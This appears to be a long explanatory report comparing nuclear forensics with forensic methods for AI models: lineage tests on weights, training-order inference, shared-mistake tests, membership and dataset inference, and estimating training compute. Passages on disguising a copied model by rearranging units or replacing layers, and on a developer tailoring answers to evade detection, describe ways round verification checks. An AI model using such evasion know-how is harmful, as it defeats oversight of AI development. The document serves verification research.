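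Activation products form when neutrons from the explosion strike other atoms in the bomb or its surroundings. They can reveal the presence of materials such as steel and give some idea of how energetic the neutrons were. Very energetic neutrons suggest that the bomb used fusion as well as fission.

The working group expected first responders to know within an hour whether an explosion was nuclear. Identifying the fuel as uranium or plutonium would take hours to days, and reconstructing the design would take weeks to months. Part of the delay comes from chemistry. Ordinary alpha spectroscopy, which identifies isotopes by the energy of the particles they emit, cannot distinguish americium-241 from plutonium-238, so technicians have to separate the elements chemically first. *First Measurements of Nuclear Detonation Debris with Decay Energy Spectroscopy* (2021) describes using decay energy spectroscopy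 on trinitite, the glass left by the first American nuclear test. The method could complement the usual ones, whose chemical preparation takes time and averages out differences within a sample.

### The Soviet test of 1949 and North Korea's tests

The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers. More flights followed, and chemists separated the fission products from the filters.

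The American analysts had to rule out a reactor accident. A bomb creates all its fission products at once, so isotopes with different half-lives should all give the same date of origin. In a reactor, fission products build up over months while the short-lived ones keep decaying, so their proportions do not fit any single date. They concluded that a bomb similar in composition to the first American one had exploded somewhere in Asia between 26 and 29 August. President Truman announced the news on 23 September.

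North Korea's six underground tests between 2006 and 2017 left analysts much less debris to study, because the rock trapped nearly all of it. Xenon is the fission product most likely to escape, because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep through cracks. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a monitoring station in northern Canada detected xenon-133, and analysts used weather models to trace it back to North Korea. The international monitoring network found no radioactive trace of the 2009 test.

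In 2013 the network detected xenon at Takasaki in Japan 55 days after the test. By then only about one in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 atoms would have remained, compared with about one in 25 for the longer-lived xenon-131m, not counting the xenon-131m added by decaying iodine. The ratio between the two was consistent with a fission event more than 50 days earlier. Analysts could not tell from the ratio whether the bomb contained uranium or plutonium, and in principle a reactor could have released the same gases. They relied on seismic waves for the time, place and approximate size of the explosion, and the xenon supported the conclusion that it was nuclear.

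### From diagnosis to attribution

Neither case required anyone to work out from debris alone who had tested the bomb. North Korea announced its tests, and in 1949 the wind pattern and politics left the Soviet Union as the only serious candidate. That context mattered because Soviet designers had copied the American plutonium bomb with the help of spies, so the debris resembled that of an American bomb. An analyst who had only matched the debris against known designs might have named the wrong country.

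The 2008 working group distinguished between diagnosing a known state's test and attributing an unknown device. Physics and experience of one's own bombs may be enough for diagnosis, but to attribute a device, investigators must link its fuel to one producer among many. The simulations of reactors and enrichment plants had shown that theory alone often leaves several candidates. Knowing whether the fuel is plutonium or uranium does not narrow the field much either. By the group's count, seven countries had exploded plutonium bombs and six others had enough separated civilian plutonium to make one, while more than 40 had enough highly enriched uranium. The group concluded that investigators should use measurements of real samples whenever possible, because each producer's habits leave differences that a general model cannot predict.

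A national nuclear forensics library is one way to provide those measurements. A state records the characteristics of the nuclear and radioactive material it makes, uses and stores, and ideally keeps physical samples too. When another country seizes material, the state can check whether it matches its records without sharing the whole library. Samples are valuable because a laboratory can re-examine them with better instruments or look for an impurity that nobody thought to measure before.

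The working group preferred a shared international database, but saw serious obstacles to one. Fuel companies guard the exact composition of their products. Russia, unlike the United States, treated even the isotopic composition of its weapon-grade plutonium as secret. The IAEA had confidential data on civilian material under safeguards, but none on weapons material. Some states might also refuse to take part, or might submit altered samples. A state could still gain from cooperating, since accurate records would make others less likely to wrongly blame it for an attack.

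The group discussed a proposal by Michael May, Jay Davis and Raymond Jeanloz to use hashing, which turns a record into a short code, to reduce the need for secrecy. Investigators could compare the code for their sample with the stored codes without reading the records. But two measurements of the same plutonium differ slightly, and ordinary hashing turns even a small difference into a completely different code. The participants would have to agree on how to round every measurement, and values near a rounding boundary could still fail to match.

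### Ruling sources out

Even an incomplete library can help investigators rule out a source. If a country has only ever made plutonium in one type of reactor, and the seized plutonium clearly came from another type, investigators can rule out that country as the producer without knowing who made it. After an attack, such a result might prevent retaliation against an innocent country. The working group feared that pressure for a quick answer could lead a government to make a mistaken or opportunistic accusation.

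A government that searches its own library and reports no match is clearing itself, so others would want to see samples or have an independent laboratory repeat the comparison. Investigators who rule out sources one by one also cannot safely blame the last one left unless they know their list is complete. The material may have come from a forgotten stock or an undeclared plant, and whoever supplied it may have mixed material from several sources to confuse investigators. The working group thought some kinds of mixing would probably fail, noting that inspectors had detected North Korea's attempt to blend plutonium from different reprocessing campaigns. It expected mixing to mislead analysts less often than it delayed an investigation or made forensics less useful.

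### The state of the American capability

In 2008 the working group estimated that 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the American national laboratories, and that an emergency would require two to three times as many. The National Academies committee found in 2021 that the technical work had improved over the previous decade. Analysts could support attribution faster, partly because they had learned to do some tasks at the same time, and staff were still adding to databases and sample archives. But funding had grown only until 2016, and the committee warned that the capability would decline without steady support.

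Some of the problems it described were organisational. The Department of Homeland Security had stopped recruiting students to its graduate fellowship in 2015 because it believed it had trained enough specialists, although experienced staff would keep retiring. Only a few people in the programme could explain what a working capability should look like. Laboratories calculated and expressed uncertainty in different ways. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum moved several of the department's duties to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories.

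The committee also worried about access to reference data. Officials told it more than once that the walls between classified databases "would come down" in a crisis. The committee called this a mistake and urged agencies to practise sharing data beforehand, on the real systems, with people who do not normally have access. It also proposed a programme to obtain and analyse more foreign nuclear material. It thought a complete worldwide collection was impossible but also unnecessary, because better understanding how production methods affect materials would help analysts predict the characteristics of materials they had never seen.

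## Can weights show that one model was made from another?

Tracing lineage is the best-developed part of model forensics because training starts from random weights, which affect where in the network each learned function ends up. Two developers who train identical networks on identical data will therefore get different arrangements of these functions. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model usually keeps its arrangement. If two models share an arrangement, one developer very probably copied the other's weights, or both copied a third model's.

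Nuclear examiners have nothing quite so convenient, since two reactors of the same design can make almost identical plutonium.

### Testing for independent starts

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds statistical tests on this idea. The null hypothesis, the assumption that a test can reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. The paper treats only the starting weights as random, so two models with separate random starting weights are independent even if their developers used the same data or one developer trained on the other model's outputs.

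The models in the study are stacks of blocks, each containing a layer of several thousand hidden units. A hidden unit combines its inputs using one set of weights and passes the result on using another. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. The random choice of starting weights and the usual training methods treat every position in the layer alike, so the same training procedure was equally likely to produce the model with its units in any other order.

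This lets examiners create comparison copies without training anything. They measure how closely the first model's weights match the second's, position by position. They then shuffle the first model's units at random, measure again, and repeat this T times. If the models are independent, the original order is nothing special, and each of the T + 1 versions has the same chance of being the closest match. Statisticians call such versions exchangeable. Leaving ties aside, the p-value is:

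p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match better than the original) / (T + 1)

Zhu and colleagues used 99 copies, so when no copy matched better than the original, p was 1/100. Independent models would produce a p-value that low only once in a hundred comparisons, but this does not mean there is a 1% chance that these two models are independent. The p-value is exact because it follows from the symmetry of the units, not from experience with earlier cases.

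The proof assumes that the random starting weights and the training method treat all hidden units alike. A method that trained some units faster than others because of their position would violate this. Only one of the two models has to meet the assumption, so a developer who knows how her own model was trained can test another model without trusting its developer. The comparison also requires both models to have the same architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and units.

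With 99 copies, p can never fall below 0.01. To get smaller values without making millions of copies, the researchers pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once. If a layer has h units and d is the difference in position within each pair, the rank correlation is:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h³ − h)

When every unit pairs with the one in the same position, every d is zero and r is 1. Random pairing gives an r near zero. Statisticians know how far r is likely to vary from zero by chance, so a standard formula converts r into a p-value. The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

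### The results for 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tried these methods on 21 open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights). All had the architecture of the seven-billion-weight model in Meta's Llama family. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related and 141 were independent.

The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The unit-pairing method gave them p-values below about 2 × 10<sup>-308</sup>, too small for the software to represent. The p-values for independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The tests could also distinguish models that looked alike from the outside. They found that the chat model Vicuna 1.5 was related to Llama 2 but Vicuna 1.1 was not. They also found that the original Llama and Llama 2 were independent, although Meta made both.

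The test still detected the relationship after extensive fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made from Code Llama, which was made from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues put the further training since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, yet the p-value was still too small to represent. In a comparison of larger models, they also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

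Like the error bar on a uranium age, these tiny p-values cover only one source of error, so they should not be read as overall error rates. A mislabeled file, or a mistake about how a model was trained, is far more likely than two independent models matching this closely by chance.

### Matching activations

A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its units so that they no longer line up with the original's, without changing how the model behaves. The permutation test would then probably miss the relationship, so Zhu and colleagues developed another test that does not depend on the order of the units or on assumptions about how the models were trained.

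The method uses activations, the numbers that hidden units produce when a model processes text. In these models, each hidden unit calculates a gate activation and an up-projection activation, then multiplies them. The researchers feed the same text to both models and pair their units by the similarity of their gate activations. They then pair the units again by their up-projection activations and check whether the two pairings agree. The researchers conjecture that nobody can move a unit's gate without moving its up-projection too, so the pairings should agree if one model is a rearranged copy of the other.

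This test does not give an exact p-value, because two independent models might learn similar features from similar data, and the pairings could then agree even without copying. The evidence that this rarely happens comes from experiments. Scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, while every related pair scored close to zero.

The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the scores were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The researchers saw no false positives, but an examiner using the common 5% cut-off would have wrongly linked the models at 18 billion tokens. One low score in four is not alarming, but 18 billion tokens is under 1% of what Meta used for Llama 2, so it would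 be worth repeating the experiment with a fully trained pair.

To simulate someone trying to disguise a copy, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden layers of Vicuna 1.5 one at a time. Each new layer started from random weights and was trained to imitate the layer it replaced. The test still linked all 32 replacements to Llama 2. The weakest score, about 10<sup>-26</sup>, was for a layer that imitated the original poorly. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot list every possible disguise, so these results do not show that the test would withstand all of them.

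Because the test does not need matching architectures, it can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta had said it made the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by cutting down the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The researchers worked out which of the larger model's 32 blocks probably supplied the smaller model's 28 blocks. Within the first block, Meta had apparently kept 8,192 of 14,336 hidden units, choosing them from across the whole layer. For older models such as GPT-2, whose units have no gates, the researchers trained substitute layers with gates and compared those. This gave a score of about 10<sup>-61</sup> for GPT-2 and a model fine-tuned from it, compared with 0.36 or more for unrelated pairs.

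None of these tests can show whether one model was made from the other or both were made from a third. Two models that different companies fine-tuned from Llama 2 are related to each other in the same sense that each is related to Llama 2, so examiners need other evidence, such as release dates, to establish who copied whom.

Examiners also need the weights of both models. This is a serious limitation if a developer secretly pretrains a huge model and declares only a small fine-tuning run, because examiners cannot compare the declared model with one they don't have. They can still compare it with the declared parent if that parent is public, and if the tests find no relationship, the declaration is probably false. But if the developer claims to have trained from scratch, comparing the model with every public one could not rule out a secret parent.

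### Traces of training order

Many companies keep their weights private and let customers use a model only by sending it text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and written on again, often leaving the older writing faintly visible. In a language model, later training examples likewise weaken the effects of earlier ones without fully erasing them. A model therefore tends to assign a higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from earlier.

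Suppose Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's product is based on it. She takes a random sample of her training texts and measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each. Then she calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which she trained her model on the texts. If Alice shuffled her data, as developers usually do, the order is unrelated to the texts themselves, so the expected correlation is zero for any model unconnected with her training run, even if Bob trained on the same texts. Alice can therefore compute an exact p-value without access to Bob's weights. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, and she can reduce this noise by comparing Bob's probabilities with those of an unrelated model.

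This test requires Alice's record of her training order. Developers often keep their training data secret because of copyright claims or competition, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outside examiner would also need proof that Alice made the record before the dispute. Otherwise she could query Bob's model and then invent an order to fit the results.

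The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. The p-value was around 10<sup>-8</sup> or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. They also found an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One model described as trained on data without duplicates showed traces of the training order of the version of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>-60</sup>.

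The traces were still detectable after much more training. One OLMo model had trained on 544 billion more tokens after its first pass through the data, and a test using the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10<sup>-10</sup>. For a later version, the p-value was below 10<sup>-4</sup> after another 2.3 trillion tokens.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test takes many queries. The 544-billion-token result required 64 million tokens of queries, and the 2.3-trillion-token result required 256 million. The researchers estimated that a 64-million-token test of GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, would have cost about $179 at May 2025 prices. That is cheap for a legal dispute, but a company might notice so many queries.

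Testing is much harder when Alice cannot query Bob's model and has only text that he has published. She can count the phrases that his text shares with different parts of her training data, but this took several hundred thousand tokens even when Bob used her model unchanged. She can also retrain copies of her model on reshuffled data from the end of her run, and check whether Bob's text fits the original better than the copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough for this, but retraining takes a lot of compute. In experiments with very small models, this second method also lost much of its power once Bob had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as Alice had used.

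### Comparing answers

Measuring how often two models give the same answers to the same questions is a simpler approach, but models can agree without sharing weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained separately on similar data. The two models' outputs agreed 80% of the time, while one of them agreed only 77% of the time with a model fine-tuned from it. An existing test based on agreement would have given the separately trained models a p-value of about 10<sup>-5</sup>, wrongly indicating that they were related.

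Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, try to control such errors by considering many possible ancestors together. They give the suspect model and all the candidates about 100,000 unfinished sentences, and measure how much each candidate's continuations differ from the suspect's. They then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all were equally distant. If it is, they move it to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates, until none stands out.

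The method is meant to produce a short list that contains every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The researchers tested it on 455 models with up to about three billion weights, relying on developers' statements of which model each came from. When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

The mathematical guarantee holds only as the number of sentences grows without limit, and the proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates closest to the suspect. This definition excludes the hard case, in which an unrelated model resembles the suspect more than the suspect's real parent does. Qiu and colleagues report that models from the same family can mislead the method, and that similarity fades with each generation. A grandparent will usually be further from the suspect than a parent, so the proof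 does not cover it, although the method generally found both in the experiments. In practice, unrelated models also vary in their distance from the suspect. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' comparison, ten models unrelated to a Pythia model agreed with it between 49% and 65% of the time.

The guarantee also limits only how often the list omits a true ancestor. The list may still include models that aren't ancestors, so the method is better suited to choosing which models to investigate than to accusing anyone.

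Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look instead for unusual mistakes that two models share, much as scholars trace copies of old manuscripts by the variants they inherited. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam-style test and keep only those where the source model picks a wrong answer by a clear margin and picks it again when the options are reordered. Among these, they favour mistakes that an unrelated model does not make. They then give the suspect model the best 40 questions and count how often its answers match the source model's.

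In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its source on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched the source on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the counts were 32 and 21. The full experiment used 56 models in 770 pairs. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged, Stemma identified 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It identified 93.5% of the related pairs in a separate set of 1,260 pairs, which included models running with different instructions and settings.

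The best of the four older methods identified 19.4% in the main experiment. Much of the gap between it and Stemma came from differences in how the questions were formatted for different models. When the researchers used the same plain format throughout, the best older method reached 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. The 1% error rate applies only to this collection of models and could be higher for others. By contrast, the error rate of Zhu and colleagues' permutation test follows from the test's assumptions.

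Stemma's biggest limitation for enforcement is its assumption that the suspect does not adapt to the test. Zhang and colleagues allow for a developer who knows how the method works in general, but not for one who filters the questions or changes the model's answers to avoid detection. A state that had broken an agreement would have a strong motive to do this. The researchers suggest using private or more varied questions, and warn against relying on Stemma alone to attribute a model or take action against its developer.

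### Copied behaviour without copied weights

Distillation falls outside a weight-based independence test because the distilled model, called the student, can start from its own random weights. Many internal arrangements could produce the outputs of the original model, called the teacher, and the teacher's text doesn't determine which of the student's hidden units should go where. Even if the student imitates the teacher well, pairing their units by position should therefore give a correlation near zero, and Zhu and colleagues would correctly call the models independent.

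This result would show only that the tests found no sign of copied weights. The student may still have benefited from the computing used to train its teacher, so the result would not clear the student's developer of copying. A developer can also fine-tune one company's open model on answers from another company's private model. The weights would then link the product to the open model but provide no evidence about the private one.

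A developer who distills a model can also copy its weights. DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from GPT-2, scored about 10<sup>-63</sup> against it in the activation-matching test. Zhu and colleagues class the two as related, which under their definition means DistilGPT2 did not start from independent random weights.

Tests that compare answers can detect distillation, and Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related to their teachers. Stemma and a weight-based test could therefore give opposite answers about the same two models and both be right. The training-order test might also detect distillation in principle, since the text a model writes carries faint traces of its training order. But the researchers tested it on models that developers had fine-tuned or made by averaging several sets of weights, so their results don't show whether enough of those traces would reach a student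 model trained from scratch.

Examiners who have both models can learn more by comparing both their weights and their outputs. If the weights appear independent but the models share many unusual mistakes, distillation is a plausible explanation. The developers may instead have trained on the same data, or on text from the same third model, and examiners cannot tell from either comparison which of these happened.

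## Can weights show what data and how much compute a model was trained with?

Each training text changes a model's weights slightly, usually so that the model predicts that text a little better. Examiners can look for this improvement to learn about the training data, even though the weights contain no list of the training texts. The weights also contain no count of the operations used in training, and examiners have much less evidence of how much compute the developer used.

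Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. Dataset inference does the same for a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. Property inference estimates general features of the training data, such as the share of computer code in it.

### Recognising a single document

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. An unusually low loss suggests that the developer trained the model on the text, but the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict, like a standard copyright notice.

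Early experiments often mixed up these explanations. For example, researchers compared Wikipedia pages written before a model's training with pages written afterwards, and the two groups differed in subject and wording. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) points out that on several such benchmarks, classifiers with no access to the model beat the published methods.

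In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched training texts and outside texts for wording and, where they could, for date and quality. They tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods averaged 0.68. One of them just compares the model's loss on a text with the text's size after standard compression, and it reached only 0.59 on pretraining data. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved AUCs by up to 0.42, so a bad comparison group can matter more than the choice of method.

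Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train many comparison models, some with the text and some without it, and see which group the suspect model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 comparison models for each test, on models with up to about a billion weights. No inspectorate could afford to train that many models at frontier scale, and the AUC in the study stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

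An experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how strong the evidence could be in the best case. They collected 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training with the chosen documents inserted into the data, and compared the resulting model with the developer's own, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

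In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared only once. The inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of these pairs, so training on a document just once usually leaves a trace. However, predictability varied a lot between documents for other reasons. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If inspectors used it to screen 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, they would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998.

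Some documents are easier to detect than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of text, they caught 52% of the inserted posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of the full-length scientific papers. Repetition also helps. They caught 79% of the papers they had inserted eight times, though this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Fine-tuned models are also much more vulnerable to this kind of detection than pretrained ones, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). An examiner might therefore have a better chance of recognising a small, specialised dataset that a developer added at the end of training than a web page from pretraining.

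### Recognising a collection

Dataset inference combines many weak signals. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Examiners calculate several membership scores for the suspect texts and for similar comparison texts that the developer cannot have used. They use some of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores. They then test the remaining texts to see whether the suspect collection looks more like training data than the comparison collection, which gives a p-value.

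This can work with few documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive. That figure assumes examiners can compare the model with an otherwise identical one, which they never could in practice. With a model trained on the same data in a different random order, they would need 14 pairs. With only a checkpoint from before the training stage began, they would need 87.

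The comparison texts must be very similar to the suspect ones, because training on some documents also improves a model's predictions of others like them. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers on arXiv, a public repository. The average loss per token fell by 0.042 on arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted, and by only a further 0.023 on those they had. An examiner who compared a set of arXiv papers with ordinary web pages could therefore find what looked like strong evidence of training on those papers when the developer had used only other arXiv papers. Testing more papers would not fix this, because training on other arXiv papers lowers the loss on all of them.

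Good comparison texts are also hard to find. Authors and publishers rarely keep a matching set of unpublished work, and *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that someone could deliberately supply mismatched texts to support a false accusation. The paper proposes generating the comparison texts with a language model, but acknowledges that differences between generated and human writing may also distort the result.

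Under an agreement, dataset inference would work better for confirming declared data than for finding undeclared data. A developer that wants to prove it used a declared dataset can hold back some matching documents before training and give them to inspectors afterwards. Inspectors looking for undeclared data must guess which collection to test, then find a fair comparison for it without the developer's help.

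### Traces in the vocabulary

Examiners can start property inference with the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects how common different strings were in the sample. In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this order to estimate the mix of languages and code in the text used to train several commercial tokenizers.

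But the developer may not have trained the model on the text used to build its vocabulary. In *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a forum discussion, one commenter claimed that about a third of the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were spam, and guessed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary before cleaning its data. If so, the spam tokens reflect what OpenAI collected, much of which it may have discarded before training. A developer can also borrow another company's tokenizer.

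The weights can help show whether a token appeared in a model's training data. The model represents each token with its own row of numbers, called an embedding. If a token never appears in the training data, its row tends to stay near its random starting values, or to shrink if training uses weight decay, which steadily pulls unused weights towards zero.

In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Its documentation, *gpt-oss*, describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an independent analysis from September 2025, looked for further evidence in the embeddings, which have one row per token. About 936 of the 201,088 tokens had unusually short rows and had probably never appeared in training. The analysis also used queries to GPT-5 to argue that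 OpenAI had trained that model on phrases from adult websites. OpenAI may not have collected the websites themselves, since the phrases could have come from lists for content-blocking software on the code-sharing site GitHub. One reader objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the explanation for the short rows assumed OpenAI had applied weight decay to them without confirming it.

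Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, dealt with this problem by finding untrained rows to compare against. The embedding table of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 243 rows that no text can use, because they only pad the table to a convenient size. Thirteen of the 256 byte values also cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text. The researchers examined the 128 byte values that encode non-English characters and symbols in four models, and in each model the rows that looked untrained were exactly those 13. This is good evidence that the method can recognise a token that a model was never trained on, because the researchers knew the right answer from the rules of UTF-8.

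It is much harder to tell how often a token appeared in a model's training data. Rows tend to get longer as tokens become more common, but in three of the four models they get shorter again above a certain frequency, which differs between models. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates from the weights with estimates from public text. The two agreed to within about 12% for one model and a factor of four for another, but for the other two models the estimates from the weights were 50 to 60 times lower. Even the close agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because the researchers had to assume what mix of public text resembled the real training data.

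The method also estimates only a token's share of the training data. Qwen3.8's developer has not disclosed the total number of training tokens, so the researchers converted shares into counts using the 36 trillion tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3.

### Reading weights or recognising a famous dataset

A correct guess about training data doesn't always come from the weights. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the raw weights of small neural networks and, for example, name the game a network had learned to play. They called a language model's reading and writing of weights "weight-space programming". *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested the reading part with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received the weights of small image-recognition networks as plain text, without any tools or the name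 of the dataset.

Opus correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, for networks trained on it, but it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. For a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Opus described the training data as animal photographs and stated 70% confidence.

Ahmed also renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which moved the vehicle categories to new positions. Opus still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, so it was using real information in the weights. But it then named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of all nine pairs of categories were wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45% and, by its own account, the guess rested partly on how common that dataset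 is.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and a model with tools might do better. Still, human examiners could easily make the same mistake. If everyone in the field trains on the same few web collections, an examiner who names one of them will often be right without having learned anything from the weights. A fair test should include models with unusual training data but an ordinary size and layout.

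Opus also worked out that one network had gone through about three training steps, this time from evidence in the weights. The networks used batch normalisation, a component that keeps running averages. By default, each training step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new value, so after three steps the starting value is multiplied by 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.729. As in dating by radioactive decay, the fraction remaining indicates how much training has taken place, but it quickly becomes too small to be useful. Only about 0.5% of the starting value remains after 50 steps, and the single stage of OLMo 2 training that Banaei and colleagues repeated took 23,852 steps. Large language models also generally don't use batch normalisation.

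### The number missing from the compute formula

Training compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

Examiners can count N directly, but some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and examiners must use only those weights in the formula. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* reports that the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so an examiner who used the total would overestimate the compute about 23 times.

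D is the real problem. A file of eight billion weights is the same size whether the developer trained them on one trillion tokens or 36 trillion. Both cases appear among the estimates in *UberWeb* (2026):

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 | 1 | 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 36 | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
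| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 9 | 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The smallest of these models took slightly more compute than one eight times its size.

Researchers who publish such estimates take D from the developers' documents. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training models on the Hugging Face platform, combines each model's structure with information from its documentation and related papers. When the documents don't give D, researchers have to guess. *Limite 1B* (2026) assumes that Qwen3.5 trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen3.8.

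Nobody appears to have validated a method of estimating a frontier model's training compute from its weights alone. The work on embeddings may be the closest, but it requires knowing the total number of tokens.

### Working backwards from performance

In principle, examiners could infer D from how well the model predicts text, using a scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022, in their paper on a model called Chinchilla:

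L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Solving for D gives:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N<sup>α</sup>)]<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The law predicts a loss of about 1.857. An examiner who measured exactly that loss would recover the right D, but a small error makes a large difference:

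| Measured loss | Inferred tokens (trillions) | Inferred compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.867 | 10 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1.857 | 15 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1.847 | 24 | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The data penalty adds only 0.084 to the loss, so an error of 0.01 in the loss is about 12% of the penalty. The exponent 1/β then makes the percentage error in D three to five times larger. If an agreement set its limit at 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whether the developer appeared to have exceeded the limit could depend on an error of about half a percent in the loss.

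An error in the constants has the same effect. If the true value of E were 0.01 higher, the inferred D would rise from 15 trillion to 24 trillion. If it were 0.09 higher, no amount of data could account for the measured loss. Other researchers have since re-estimated the constants, so this example illustrates the method but would not be reliable for judging a real model.

In a real case, the range would be much wider, because the constants hold only for a particular kind of data, architecture and test text. A developer with cleaner data or a better architecture can reach the same loss with fewer tokens, so the formula would overestimate its compute, and the developer could wrongly appear to have cheated. If a developer trained on poor data, the formula would underestimate its compute.

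Later stages of training make the inference harder. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which would lower the inferred D even though the developer had done more training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem and is then trained on their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for generating the answers, checking them against a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. The finished model contains no record of how many answers it generated during training.

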